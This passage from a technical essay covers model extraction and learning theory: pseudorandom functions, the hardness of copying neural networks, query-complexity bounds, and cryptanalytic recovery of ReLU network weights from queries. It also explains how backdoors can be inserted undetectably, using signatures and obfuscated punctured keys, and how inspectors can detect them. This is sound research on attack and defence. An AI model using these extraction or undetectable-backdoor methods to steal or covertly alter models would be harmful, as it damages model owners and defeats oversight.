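Suppose a learner could copy functions from this family well enough to predict 60% of their answers. An experimenter could then use the learner to violate the second condition. The experimenter has a box that contains either *f*ₛ or a truly random function, and proceeds as follows.

1. The experimenter runs the learner, passes each of its queries to the box and returns the box's answers.
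2. When the learner outputs its copy, the experimenter picks 1,000 new inputs at random and compares the copy's predictions with the box's answers.
3. If the copy is right more than 550 times, the experimenter concludes that the box contains *f*ₛ.

If the box contains *f*ₛ, the copy should be right about 600 times. If it contains a truly random function, the copy will be right about 500 times and hardly ever more than 550, because each new answer is an independent coin toss. The test inputs are almost certainly new to the learner, since a polynomial number of queries covers a negligible share of the 2^*n* possible inputs.

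The experiment would therefore distinguish the two cases, which is impossible if the family is pseudorandom, so no such learner exists. The argument also rules out learners that use random examples, since the experimenter can produce these by querying random inputs. With more test inputs, it rules out learners with only 51% accuracy too. After any feasible number of queries, an attacker can do only negligibly better on new inputs than by tossing a coin. Servedio credits this observation to Valiant's 1984 paper. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) extends it to quantum learners, provided the family is secure against quantum computers.

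### Neural networks that resist queries

A neural network takes real numbers, and a query can reveal its exact numerical output, so the argument about bits does not immediately apply. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved a version that applies to these networks. Three of the four authors had developed the 2021 algorithm that uses queries to learn networks with one hidden layer.

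Their theorem concerns constant-depth ReLU networks whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs *d*. The learner can query the network at any point in *d*-dimensional space and must output a function whose average squared error is at most 1/16 on inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. They prove that no efficient learner can do this for all such networks if either of two cryptographic assumptions holds.

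- **Decisional Diffie–Hellman** concerns powers of a fixed element *g* in a suitable algebraic group. Given *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* for secret random exponents, no efficient algorithm can distinguish *g*^*ab* from a random power of *g*.
- **Learning with Errors** is a relative of parity with noise that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number *q*. Given random lists *x* and the values of *w*·*x* plus a small error, for a secret list *w*, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these values from random numbers.

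The proof starts with a pseudorandom function on bits and turns it into a continuous function that is just as hard to learn. Daniely and Vardi (2021) devised this "lift" for learners that use random examples, in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*. Reading each positive coordinate of a Gaussian input as 1 and each negative one as 0 gives uniformly random bits, but a ReLU network cannot compute them exactly because its output is continuous and the bits jump from 0 to 1 at zero.

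The lifted network therefore uses a steep ramp, which rises from 0 to 1 as the coordinate goes from −δ to δ. Within the ramp, the inner network receives a fraction instead of a bit, and its response could reveal something about the key. To prevent this, a second component computes a penalty for each coordinate. The penalty is 1 within the ramp and falls to 0 when the coordinate is 2δ away from 0. The lifted network subtracts the total penalty from the inner network's output and replaces any negative result with 0.

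With two inputs and δ = 0.01, the network behaves like this:

| Input | Bits the inner network receives | Penalty | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −1.3) | 1 and 0 | 0 | *f*(1, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.015) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | *f*(1, 1) − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative |
| (0.8, 0.005) | 1 and 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who can query *f* only on bit strings can compute every value in the last column. The experimenter can therefore answer any query from a learner of neural networks by reading the signs, querying the box for one bit and subtracting the penalty. Querying points between the bit strings gives the learner no extra information.

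With 100 input coordinates and δ = 0.0001, about 98% of Gaussian inputs have no coordinate close enough to zero to incur a penalty, so the network outputs a pseudorandom bit on them. A copy's squared error is at least 1/4 wherever it is off by 1/2 or more, so a copy with an average squared error of 1/16 can be that far off on at most a quarter of inputs. Rounding its outputs would predict roughly three quarters of the bits correctly, which the earlier argument rules out.

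The lift adds two hidden layers. Depth-four circuits can compute a pseudorandom function secure under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, so the theorem applies to networks with six hidden layers. Under Learning with Errors, the depth is some other constant. Chen and colleagues left open the cases between one hidden layer and six. They noted that fully settling these cases seems closely tied to an old question about how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

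Two hidden layers are enough to make a network hard to learn from random examples alone, under an assumption related to Learning with Errors. There is also a proof, which needs no assumption, that no efficient algorithm based on statistical queries can learn all two-hidden-layer networks to high accuracy. One version of this proof uses lifted parity functions, which are easy to learn by another method. The learner discards inputs with coordinates near zero, reads the signs of the rest and applies Gaussian elimination. A lower bound for statistical queries is therefore weaker evidence of secrecy than a cryptographic one.

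### How secure the assumptions are

Such hardness results have to rest on unproved assumptions. Servedio explains that if P equalled NP, meaning every problem whose solutions are quick to check was also quick to solve, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit that fits any set of examples. Polynomial-size circuits would then be efficiently learnable, and no pseudorandom function could exist.

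Widely used assumptions can turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which conjectured a lower limit on the time needed to decide whether certain logical formulas can be true. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the algorithm behind the refutation still takes far more than polynomial time. The theorem about neural networks does not depend on that hypothesis.

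Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices in November 2026, but it does not reach plain Learning with Errors. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, reports no better attack on unstructured lattices, and Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) describes the generic problem as apparently still unbroken. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break the Diffie–Hellman assumption, but the theorem needs only one of the two assumptions to hold.

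### Why a trained model is different

The hard networks in the theorem are artificial, because someone has to build each one around a secret key. Ordinary training could not find the key from labelled examples, since a training algorithm that did so would be an efficient learner of the kind the theorem rules out. The theorem does not imply that every deep network is hard to copy, and researchers have recovered some trained networks exactly.

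A model trained to do a useful task also has a weakness that a pseudorandom function lacks. If an efficient algorithm learned the task from available data, a rival with similar data can run the same algorithm without querying the model. If the original and the rival's model each classify 95% of applicants correctly, they agree on at least 90%, so computational hardness could protect only the original's behaviour on the remaining 10%.

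The rival still needs comparable loan records, so the records are the lender's main protection against a competitor. How hard the function is to learn would matter more to an attacker who wants a high-fidelity copy.

### One secret input

Behaviour that is too rare to affect a model's measured accuracy can also stay hidden. Suppose a loan form has 64 yes-or-no fields, and a dishonest employee has altered the classifier to approve one combination of answers that it would otherwise refuse. An attacker trying to extract the model knows everything about it except which combination this is.

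The attacker learns from each query only whether that one combination is the secret. A wrong guess rules out no other combination, so the attacker has to try them one by one, which takes about 2^(*n*−1) queries on average for *n* fields. For 64 fields, that is about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ queries, or about 292,000 years at a million queries a second. For 20 fields, it is about 524,000 queries, which would have cost 52 dollars at Amazon's 2016 price.

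The attacker could still make an excellent copy by ignoring the secret. If all combinations were equally likely, an otherwise perfect copy would disagree with the 64-field target on one input in 2⁶⁴.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest functions of this type, which return 1 on a single *n*-bit input and 0 on all others. No function in the class returns 1 on two different inputs, so the VC dimension is 1. A learner can output "always 0" unless it sees an example labelled 1, which reveals the secret input. Ninety random examples give the same guarantee as for the income threshold. The class is therefore very easy to PAC-learn, yet exact extraction is infeasible for large *n*. Unlike the results on pseudorandom functions, this result requires no cryptographic assumption.

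A hidden behaviour can also affect many inputs. Christiano and colleagues describe a construction by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that uses digital signatures to insert a backdoor, a change that makes the model behave differently when a secret trigger is present. Whoever inserted the backdoor can activate it on any input by altering that input slightly. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. An attacker who extracts the altered model through queries would therefore almost certainly get the same answers the original would give, and the copy would not contain the backdoor.

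### Using a copy to detect a backdoor

A copy tends to miss rare behaviour, which can help someone who already has a suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game between an inspector and a saboteur who inserts a backdoor.

1. The saboteur chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* from a known class.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The saboteur chooses a second function *f*\* from the class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
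4. The inspector receives either *f* with an ordinary random input, or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The inspector also receives a full description of the function, including its parameters. The trigger has to be random because a saboteur who could choose everything at once might make the altered function look exactly like an ordinary one.

If the class is efficiently PAC-learnable, the inspector can win efficiently when ε is small enough. The inspector trains several copies on separate batches of random examples and uses each one to predict the answer for the suspicious input. If most of the predictions differ from the function's answer, the inspector concludes that the input is a trigger. When *f* and *f*\* differ on one input in a million, a batch of 200,000 examples has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered answer, so most copies learn only the normal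 behaviour. This method needs only the function's answers, so a customer with query access could use it too.

Some backdoors are easy to detect even when the function is hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues consider a collection of 2^*n* random functions, each with one special input whose answer the saboteur can set. Learning such a function is infeasible, but its description includes the special input, so the inspector can find it by reading the description. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the inspector only needs to count the tests an input passes through before it reaches a leaf. Only about one input in a million reaches a leaf 20 tests deep, so an unusually deep leaf is suspicious.

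But access to the description does not always help. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that, given two equally long programs with identical behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. Christiano and colleagues prove that if such obfuscators and one-way functions exist, no efficient inspector can reliably detect backdoors in general polynomial-size circuits.

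In their proof, the original program is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The saboteur replaces its key with a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer everywhere except at the trigger and does not reveal the answer there. The saboteur then writes the opposite of the correct answer into the program for the trigger. If the program contained the correct answer instead, it would behave identically to the original, so obfuscation would hide the change of key. Swapping the correct answer for the wrong one is also undetectable, because the correct answer looks like a random bit to anyone with only the punctured key. A thief who stole the whole program could not tell whether its answer on a given input was the original one or the saboteur's.

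## How many answers are needed, and whether choosing them in turn helps

When an attacker can learn a class of functions efficiently, the difficulty of copying one depends mainly on how many answers the attacker has to collect. Choosing each query based on earlier answers can cut that number from thousands to ten or barely reduce it, depending on the function class, the noise in the answers and the form of the answers.

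### A threshold between 0 and 1

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the target model returns 1 at or above an unknown threshold *t* and 0 below it. The attacker wants a copy with an error of at most 0.001. As with the lender's income threshold, the attacker uses the smallest input labelled 1 as the copy's threshold.

The chance that *m* random examples all miss the stretch of length 0.001 just above the threshold *t* is 0.999 to the power *m*, which first falls below 5% when *m* is 2,995. An attacker who can invent inputs might instead make 999 fixed queries, at 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999, which always locate the threshold to within 0.001.

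An adaptive attacker first queries 0.5. If the answer is 1, the threshold is at or below 0.5, so the attacker next queries 0.25. Otherwise, the attacker queries 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that contains the threshold, so after ten answers its length is 1/1,024.

| Allowed error | Random examples (95% confidence) | Fixed queries | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 9 | 4 |
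| 0.01 | 299 | 99 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 999 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 999,999 | 20 |

Inventing the inputs reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of about three, however small the error ε. The rest of the saving comes from choosing each query after seeing the earlier answers. It grows as ε shrinks, because the number of queries is proportional to log(1/ε) when they are adaptive and to 1/ε when they are fixed in advance.

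Real inputs are rarely spread so evenly. An attacker who doesn't know the distribution of incomes can collect 2,995 unlabelled applications, sort them by income and run the same search along the sorted list. Twelve queries then reveal all 2,995 labels, giving the same guarantee as querying every application. The attacker still needs the applications, which fits Shafran and colleagues' finding that data mattered more than query policy. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, point out that a guarantee for every distribution requires some access to the distribution. Without it, all the real inputs might lie in the small gap that the queries left open.

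### Halfspaces

For halfspaces with *d* inputs, a learner needs on the order of *d*/ε random examples, whatever the distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare this with adaptive methods that need only about *d* log(1/ε) labels. With *d* = 100 and ε = 0.001, adaptive methods need about 1,000 labels instead of 100,000 random examples, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

The lower figure assumes that the inputs follow a log-concave distribution and that the border passes through its centre. Log-concave distributions, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a convex region, have a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, note that describing a halfspace to within ε takes about *d* log(1/ε) bits, so a learner that gets one bit per answer cannot manage with many fewer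 answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900 queries to recover a halfspace with 64 inputs, close to the 64 × log₂(10,000) ≈ 850 that this rate gives for an error of 0.0001 in the weights.

If the border lies far from the centre, one label is rare, and the number of queries needed depends on whether the attacker can invent inputs. If the lender's model approves only a share *p* of applicants, an attacker who picks applications from a pool needs about 1/*p* queries to find one approval. When applications have many inputs, random ones are nearly at right angles to one another, so one approval does little to help find the next. The attacker needs about *d* approvals before their average points roughly along the hidden weights.

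Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this reasoning into a proof for Gaussian inputs. An attacker who selects inputs from a pool needs about *d*/*p* labels, even with adaptive choices, unless the pool is exponentially large. An attacker who invents inputs needs about 1/*p* queries to find the first approval, and then a number roughly proportional to *d*. With *d* = 100 and *p* = 0.01, the first attacker needs about 10,000 labels, while the second needs about 100 queries plus a modest multiple of 100.

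If the target's answers are exact, the attacker can also skip most of the search for a first approval by querying points far from the centre. There, the weighted sum is so large that the threshold hardly affects the answer, and about half of all directions lead to an approval. Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that a tiny amount of noise makes this method fail, but it works against a deployed classifier that accepts any numbers and applies its formula exactly.

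The same geometry explains an example from Wang and Dughmi, in which the pool consists of points on a convex curve, such as 1,000 points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of these points from all the others. If the target gives only one point the label 1, an attacker restricted to the pool may have to query nearly all of them. But the region labelled 1 widens outside the circle, so an attacker who can query points outside the pool can find the region's direction by querying distant points and then narrow it down. Wang and Dughmi prove that for halfspaces in two dimensions, a number of invented queries proportional to log(1/ε) is enough under any distribution, provided the learner can also draw unlabelled samples from it.

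### Copying a model and learning from the world

The company that built the loan classifier had noisier labels than an attacker who copies it, so it needed more of them. If ν is the error of the best function in the company's class and *d* is now the VC dimension of that class, a learner needs on the order of

*d*(ν + ε)/ε² random examples

to get within ε of that best error. An attacker whose class contains the finished classifier needs on the order of *d*/ε answers to agree with it on all but a fraction ε of inputs. With *d* = 100, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 110,000 records for the company and 10,000 answers for the attacker, ignoring constants and logarithms.

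The difference comes from how much each label rules out. When the labels are exact, a single disagreement eliminates a candidate, so one that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 examples. With noisy records, every candidate makes mistakes, and the learner has to compare their total mistakes. On 1,000 records, the best function makes about 100 mistakes and one that is a percentage point worse makes about 110, but chance alone typically moves each total by nine or ten.

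*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) proves that even picking the candidate with the fewest mistakes is not quite optimal when the analysis takes ν into account, and neither is any other method that must output a function from the class.

The two learners also have different targets. The company predicts repayment, and its classifier is wrong about at most 11% of applicants. The attacker predicts the classifier's answers, and the copy disagrees with them on at most 1% of applicants, so its error on repayment is at most 12%. If the attacker had 10,000 loan records instead of 10,000 answers, the error under the formula would be about 13.7%. That is not much worse for a competitor, but two classifiers with errors of 11% and 13.7% could disagree on almost a quarter of applicants. The answers are therefore much more useful than loan records to an attacker who wants fidelity.

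Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) found such a gap in practice. They rebuilt text classifiers based on language models such as BERT, with similar accuracy, using only 5% as many queries as the originals had training examples. That is close to the figure of about 9% that the theory predicts in the example above, but this is partly luck, since neural networks don't satisfy the theory's assumptions.

Much of the attacker's advantage can disappear if the attacker's class does not contain the target. Suppose the best halfspace disagrees with the target on 8% of applicants. For the attacker, ν is then 0.08, and the formula gives 90,000 answers. The answers are still consistent, which might seem to help. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, in which a fixed function outside the class supplies the labels.

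The number of random examples needed depends on the diameter of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its functions disagree. For halfspaces over real numbers the diameter is infinite, and the number of examples still has to grow as 1/ε² in the worst case. If the diameter is a finite number *K*, about *K*^(1/3)/ε examples can be enough when the VC dimension *d* and the confidence are fixed. A learner with consistent labels can memorise the label of every input it has seen, but this helps only if those inputs come up again. On unseen inputs, a complicated target's labels can look just like biased coin tosses. An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a richer class that contains the target, but that class has a larger *d*.

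### When adaptive queries stop helping

With some targets, even an adaptive attacker needs many queries. Suppose the target returns 1 only on an interval of width 0.001 somewhere between 0 and 1. Until a query lands in the interval, every answer is 0 and rules out only a small range of positions, so the attacker may need about 1,000 queries, even if it can make up its own inputs. Once a query lands in the interval, the attacker can find the two ends by binary search.

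Theorists often measure this difficulty with the disagreement coefficient, θ, when attackers choose among inputs drawn from the distribution. The calculation starts with all the functions in the class that differ from the target on at most a fraction *r* of inputs. The region of disagreement contains every input on which at least two of these functions disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the region's probability to *r*, over all *r* from ε upwards.

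Threshold functions within *r* of the target have thresholds at most *r* from *t*, so they disagree only on a stretch of length 2*r*, and θ is 2. For intervals, suppose the target labels no point 1. Every interval of width up to *r* is within *r* of the target, and together these intervals cover the whole range. The ratio is therefore 1/*r*, which reaches 1,000 when ε is 0.001.

The coefficient matters for a simple adaptive method.

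1. The learner keeps every function that is consistent with the answers so far.
2. It draws an unlabelled input and requests the label only if two of the remaining functions disagree about it.
3. It discards the functions that the new label contradicts, and repeats.

If all the remaining functions are within *r* of the target, the region of disagreement has probability at most θ*r*. To halve *r*, the learner must reduce the error inside that region to about 1/(2θ), which takes about *d*θ labels. Reducing the error from near 1 to ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is on the order of *d*θ log(1/ε). As *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) notes, θ is at most 1/ε, and at that value the formula gives no fewer labels than random examples would require.

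Even so, Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that adaptive choice eventually helps for every class of finite VC dimension when labels are noise-free. Any passive learner can be converted into an active one that needs asymptotically fewer labels for all but trivial targets. This is consistent with the interval example, because finding one fixed interval of width 0.001 takes about 1,000 queries once, and each further improvement in accuracy takes few more. In the pessimistic bound, the interval shrinks along with ε, so finding it takes more queries as the required accuracy increases.

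Noisy answers limit the benefit of adaptivity more severely. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) proves that an active learner may need on the order of *d*ν²/ε² labels, compared with *d*ν/ε² for a passive one. In the example behind the proof, most of the probability falls on one common input with an obvious label. The rest, a share roughly proportional to ν, falls on about *d* rare inputs whose labels are almost random, and the learner has to work out which label is more likely for each.

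With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each coin takes on the order of 100 tosses, so 100 coins take on the order of 10,000. An active learner can use every query to toss a coin, but a passive learner sees a coin in only about one example in ten, so it needs about 100,000 examples. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (2025) that every class allows an improvement by a factor proportional to ν, and that the disagreement coefficient does not appear in the leading term.

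That saving is a factor of about ten here, however small ε becomes, because both learners need a number of answers that grows as 1/ε². Without noise, the saving can grow without limit as ε shrinks. This is one reason an owner might add random noise to a model's answers.

For some large classes, adaptive queries hardly help even without noise. *Learning circuits with few negations* (Blais, Canonne and colleagues, 2018) studies monotone rules on *n* yes-or-no fields, in which changing a "no" to "yes" can never turn an approval into a refusal. Over a wide range of ε, a learner with membership queries needs at least 2 to a power proportional to √*n*/ε queries. An algorithm that uses only uniformly random examples takes *n* to a power of that order, so queries can remove at most a logarithmic factor from the exponent. Queries do allow efficient learning in the special case of monotone rules where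 the lender's list of approved combinations is short.

### Queries sent in batches

An attacker can also send queries in a few batches and adapt only between them. For the threshold with an error of 0.001, most of the benefit of adapting comes from the first few batches.

| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

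In the two-round version, 31 evenly spaced queries divide the range into 32 parts, and another 31 divide the relevant part into 32 again. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) measures adaptivity by the number of rounds, from passive learning with one round to full adaptivity with one query per round.

Similar results hold more generally. The conversion in *Activized Learning* needs only three batches of label requests to improve on passive learning for every class of finite VC dimension, and the paper leaves open whether two would always be enough. Gentile, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning*, analysed a method that selects whole batches from a pool. The method must balance how informative each input is against how much the inputs in a batch differ, since near-duplicates waste queries. It matches the best known rates in standard settings,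 and batch size makes little difference.

Choosing all the queries in advance is sometimes almost as good as choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) surveys group testing, which began with a wartime proposal to pool soldiers' blood samples and test each pool for syphilis. An equivalent problem is to find the ten secret questions on a 1,000-question loan form when the lender refuses anyone who answers "yes" to any of them.

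An adaptive attacker answers "yes" to half the questions at a time and keeps splitting every group that causes a refusal. This takes at most 200 queries. A non-adaptive attacker fills in every form in advance, answering "yes" to each question with probability 1/10. Whenever the lender approves a form, every question answered "yes" on that form must be harmless. After 279 forms, there is at least a 95% chance that only the ten secret questions have not been ruled out.

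The random list can do this because one approval clears about 100 questions at once, whatever the other answers were. With a threshold, almost all of the 999 fixed queries are far from *t* and add no information. A fixed list needs more queries if it must be guaranteed to work for every set of *k* secret questions out of *n*. Bshouty reports that such a list needs at least on the order of *k*² log(*n*)/log(*k*) queries, and that asking in two rounds brings the number back to about *k* log *n*.

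The benefit of choosing queries in turn also depends on the form of the answers. An attacker who sees a linear model's numerical scores can fix all *d* + 1 queries in advance and still recover the model exactly. If the attacker sees only labels, fixed queries are much less effective. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) considers the equivalent problem of recovering a list of numbers from the signs of weighted sums. For a list of given complexity, the error with the standard fixed measurements falls no faster than the reciprocal of the number of measurements. If the learner can adjust the threshold for each sum after seeing earlier answers, the error falls exponentially.

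### Counting the possible answers

However cleverly an attacker chooses the queries, a limited number of short answers can distinguish only a limited number of functions. If each answer is one bit, *q* queries can produce at most 2^*q* different sequences of answers. A deterministic attacker who gets the same sequence from two targets outputs the same copy for both. To identify every function in a class *C* exactly, the attacker therefore needs

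*q* ≥ log₂|*C*|.

Choosing queries adaptively does not avoid this limit, because the earlier answers determine each next query. Random choices help very little. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014), in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, prove that a learner that succeeds at least three quarters of the time still needs log₂|*C*| − 1 queries.

A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits to set. If every setting gave a different function, there would be 2 to the power 16 billion possible functions. A hard label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits, so identifying the function exactly would take at least 4.8 billion queries. At Amazon's 2016 price, those queries would cost about $480,000.

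Many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the function, but this redundancy is small. A layer of 1,000 units has about 2^8,529 orderings, so reordering accounts for only 8,529 of the 16 million bits in its weights if each unit has 1,000 inputs. Other redundancy could be far greater, since a small change to a weight may never alter a label. The number of distinct functions is unknown.

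The bound can also be far too low. For the classifier that approves one secret combination of 64 fields, it gives 64 queries, but finding the combination takes about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ on average. An attacker gets close to the bound only if, at every stage, some query splits the remaining candidates fairly evenly. Bshouty describes a strategy that always chooses the query with the most even split and never needs more than ln |*C*| times the optimal number of queries. But it has to examine every candidate, which is impossible for a class of this size.

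The bound does not apply to an approximate copy, because the attacker no longer has to tell similar functions apart. There are infinitely many thresholds between 0 and 1, so no finite number of labels can always identify one exactly. But 1,000 evenly spaced candidates are enough for an error of 0.001, and ten bits can identify one of them. The relevant count is the number of functions that differ from one another by more than the allowed error, which for a large network may be vastly smaller than the number of parameter settings.

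Most of the attacks on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used at most 50,000 queries. With ten classes, 50,000 hard labels carry at most 166,000 bits, enough to specify about 10,000 16-bit parameters. Modern image classifiers often have millions of parameters, so this many labels cannot determine them all. An attacker can still use the labels to train a copy that agrees with the target on most ordinary images.

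The bound is lower when the model returns logits, because each answer can contain far more information. Ten logits of 16 bits each carry up to 160 bits, which lowers the bound for the billion-parameter model from 4.8 billion queries to 100 million. If the model returned a logit for each of 100,000 possible next tokens, an answer could carry up to 1.6 million bits, and the bound would fall to 10,000 queries. The logits in one answer are not independent, so the number of queries actually needed would be higher.

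## Whether trained neural networks can be recovered exactly

A copy trained on a network's answers may agree with it on most ordinary inputs, but some disagreement usually remains however carefully the attacker trains. An exact copy requires recovering the weights. Researchers have done this for some small trained networks by using the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Their successes and failures are evidence about whether ordinary training produces functions that are easy to extract or hard to extract, like those that cryptography protects.

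### Why a trained copy stops short of the original

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely training could copy a network under conditions that favoured the attacker. The target classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, with about 90% accuracy. The attacker knew the architecture and training settings, had the same training images, and labelled them with the target's answers. The copy's training then differed from the target's in little except the random starting weights and the random order of the examples, which the researchers either matched to the target's or let vary.

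| Inputs | Agreement, random choices differ | Agreement, random choices match |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Test images altered to mislead the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Even matching both choices did not give 100%, because graphics processors do not round numbers in exactly the same way on every run.

If two copies trained on the same answers disagree about a picture, at most one of them can match the target, and which one, if either, is random. The target also came from one such training run, so a copy agrees with it only about as often as two copies agree with each other. The attacker cannot fix this by training more carefully, because the answers do not determine what the network should output where the copies disagree.

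More answers would settle some of them, so 93.4% is a ceiling only for this experiment. In the same paper, copies of a house-number classifier reached 97.6% fidelity with 4,000 queries and many unlabelled images. But the figures for random noise show that a trained copy can be far from functionally equivalent to the original.

### What a kink reveals about one neuron

Papers on exact recovery call a network's units neurons. A neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. The attacks, like the query algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka, compare the network's slopes on either side of a critical point, which is a kink where a neuron switches between active and inactive.

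Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden neuron, and computes

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 5 + 3 × max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1).

An attacker who knows none of these numbers queries three points around (0, 0) and three around (1, 0).

| Input | Output | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | (1, 0) | 8 |
| (0.1, 0) | 5 | (1.1, 0) | 8.6 |
| (0, 0.1) | 5 | (1, 0.1) | 7.7 |

Near (0, 0), changing *x*₁ or *x*₂ does not change the output, so the slopes are (0, 0). Near (1, 0), raising *x*₁ by 0.1 adds 0.6 to the output and raising *x*₂ by 0.1 subtracts 0.3, so the slopes are (6, −3). The difference between the two pairs of slopes, (6, −3), is 3 times the neuron's weights, (2, −1).

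The attacker can also calculate where the kink is. With *x*₂ at 0, the output is 5 on the left and 8 + 6(*x*₁ − 1) on the right, and these two lines meet at *x*₁ = 0.5. Jagielski and colleagues use this calculation instead of a long binary search, then query the predicted point. If the output there differs from the prediction, the interval contains more than one kink. The neuron's weighted sum is zero at the kink, so 6 × 0.5 plus the constant is zero, which makes the constant −3. The attacker now has the neuron max(0, 6*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 3), which equals 3 × max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1) for every input, so the unknown scale does not affect the recovered function.

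The sign is difficult to recover in a larger network because the attacker cannot tell from the kink alone which side is active. In this example the flat side is clearly the inactive one, but in a larger network other neurons add slopes on both sides. If they add (1, 4), the attacker measures (1, 4) on the left and (7, 1) on the right, and the difference is still (6, −3). A neuron with the opposite weights, active on the left, would give the same measurements if the other neurons added (7, 1).

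### From one layer to the next

With one hidden layer, an attacker can treat every kink this way and then find the output weights by solving linear equations. According to Jagielski and Papernot, an earlier algorithm by Milli and colleagues did this in exact arithmetic but failed with the rounded numbers that computers use. Jagielski and colleagues made the method work with 64-bit outputs and tested it on networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a network with 50,000 parameters, the copy gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. For one with 100,000 parameters, it differed on two of them, after about 1.2 million queries.

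Neurons in a second hidden layer also cause kinks, but the attacker cannot set their inputs directly. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered one layer after another in this way. They compared the problem to breaking a block cipher, which also alternates secret linear steps with a known non-linear one. Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that withstand chosen inputs, whereas people who train networks mainly want them to be accurate.

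| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The errors are the largest found for inputs between 0 and 1, so these copies are functionally equivalent to their targets for almost any purpose. The deeper networks are small because, beyond the first hidden layer, the attack generally had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations.

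Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, avoided this search with the identity

max(0, *z*) = *z* + max(0, −*z*).

Giving a neuron the wrong sign changes the function only by the linear term *z*, so a copy with an adjustable linear term can correct the error. The algorithm exactly recovers networks with one hidden layer of any width in polynomial time. It requires only that the weights avoid certain coincidences, and adding a tiny random number to each weight almost always ensures this.

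To recover a three-layer network (two hidden layers and an output layer) exactly, they require the first hidden layer to be no wider than the input and the output to respond whenever any first-layer neuron's value changes. They show that most networks meet the second condition if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. Many classifiers narrow from layer to layer, so this result doesn't cover them.

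### Deeper networks

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced the search over signs with a measurement. They nudged the input in a direction that affects one neuron much more than its neighbours. The ReLU passes the neuron's change on when the neuron is active and blocks it when the neuron is inactive, so the output tends to move more on the active side. Other neurons can obscure the difference at any single kink, but repeating the test at 200 kinks gave the right sign in nearly every layer. Other methods handled the first and last hidden layers.

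"Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding the signs of all 2,048 hidden neurons took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. An earlier method would have had to search 2²⁵⁶ sign combinations for each layer.

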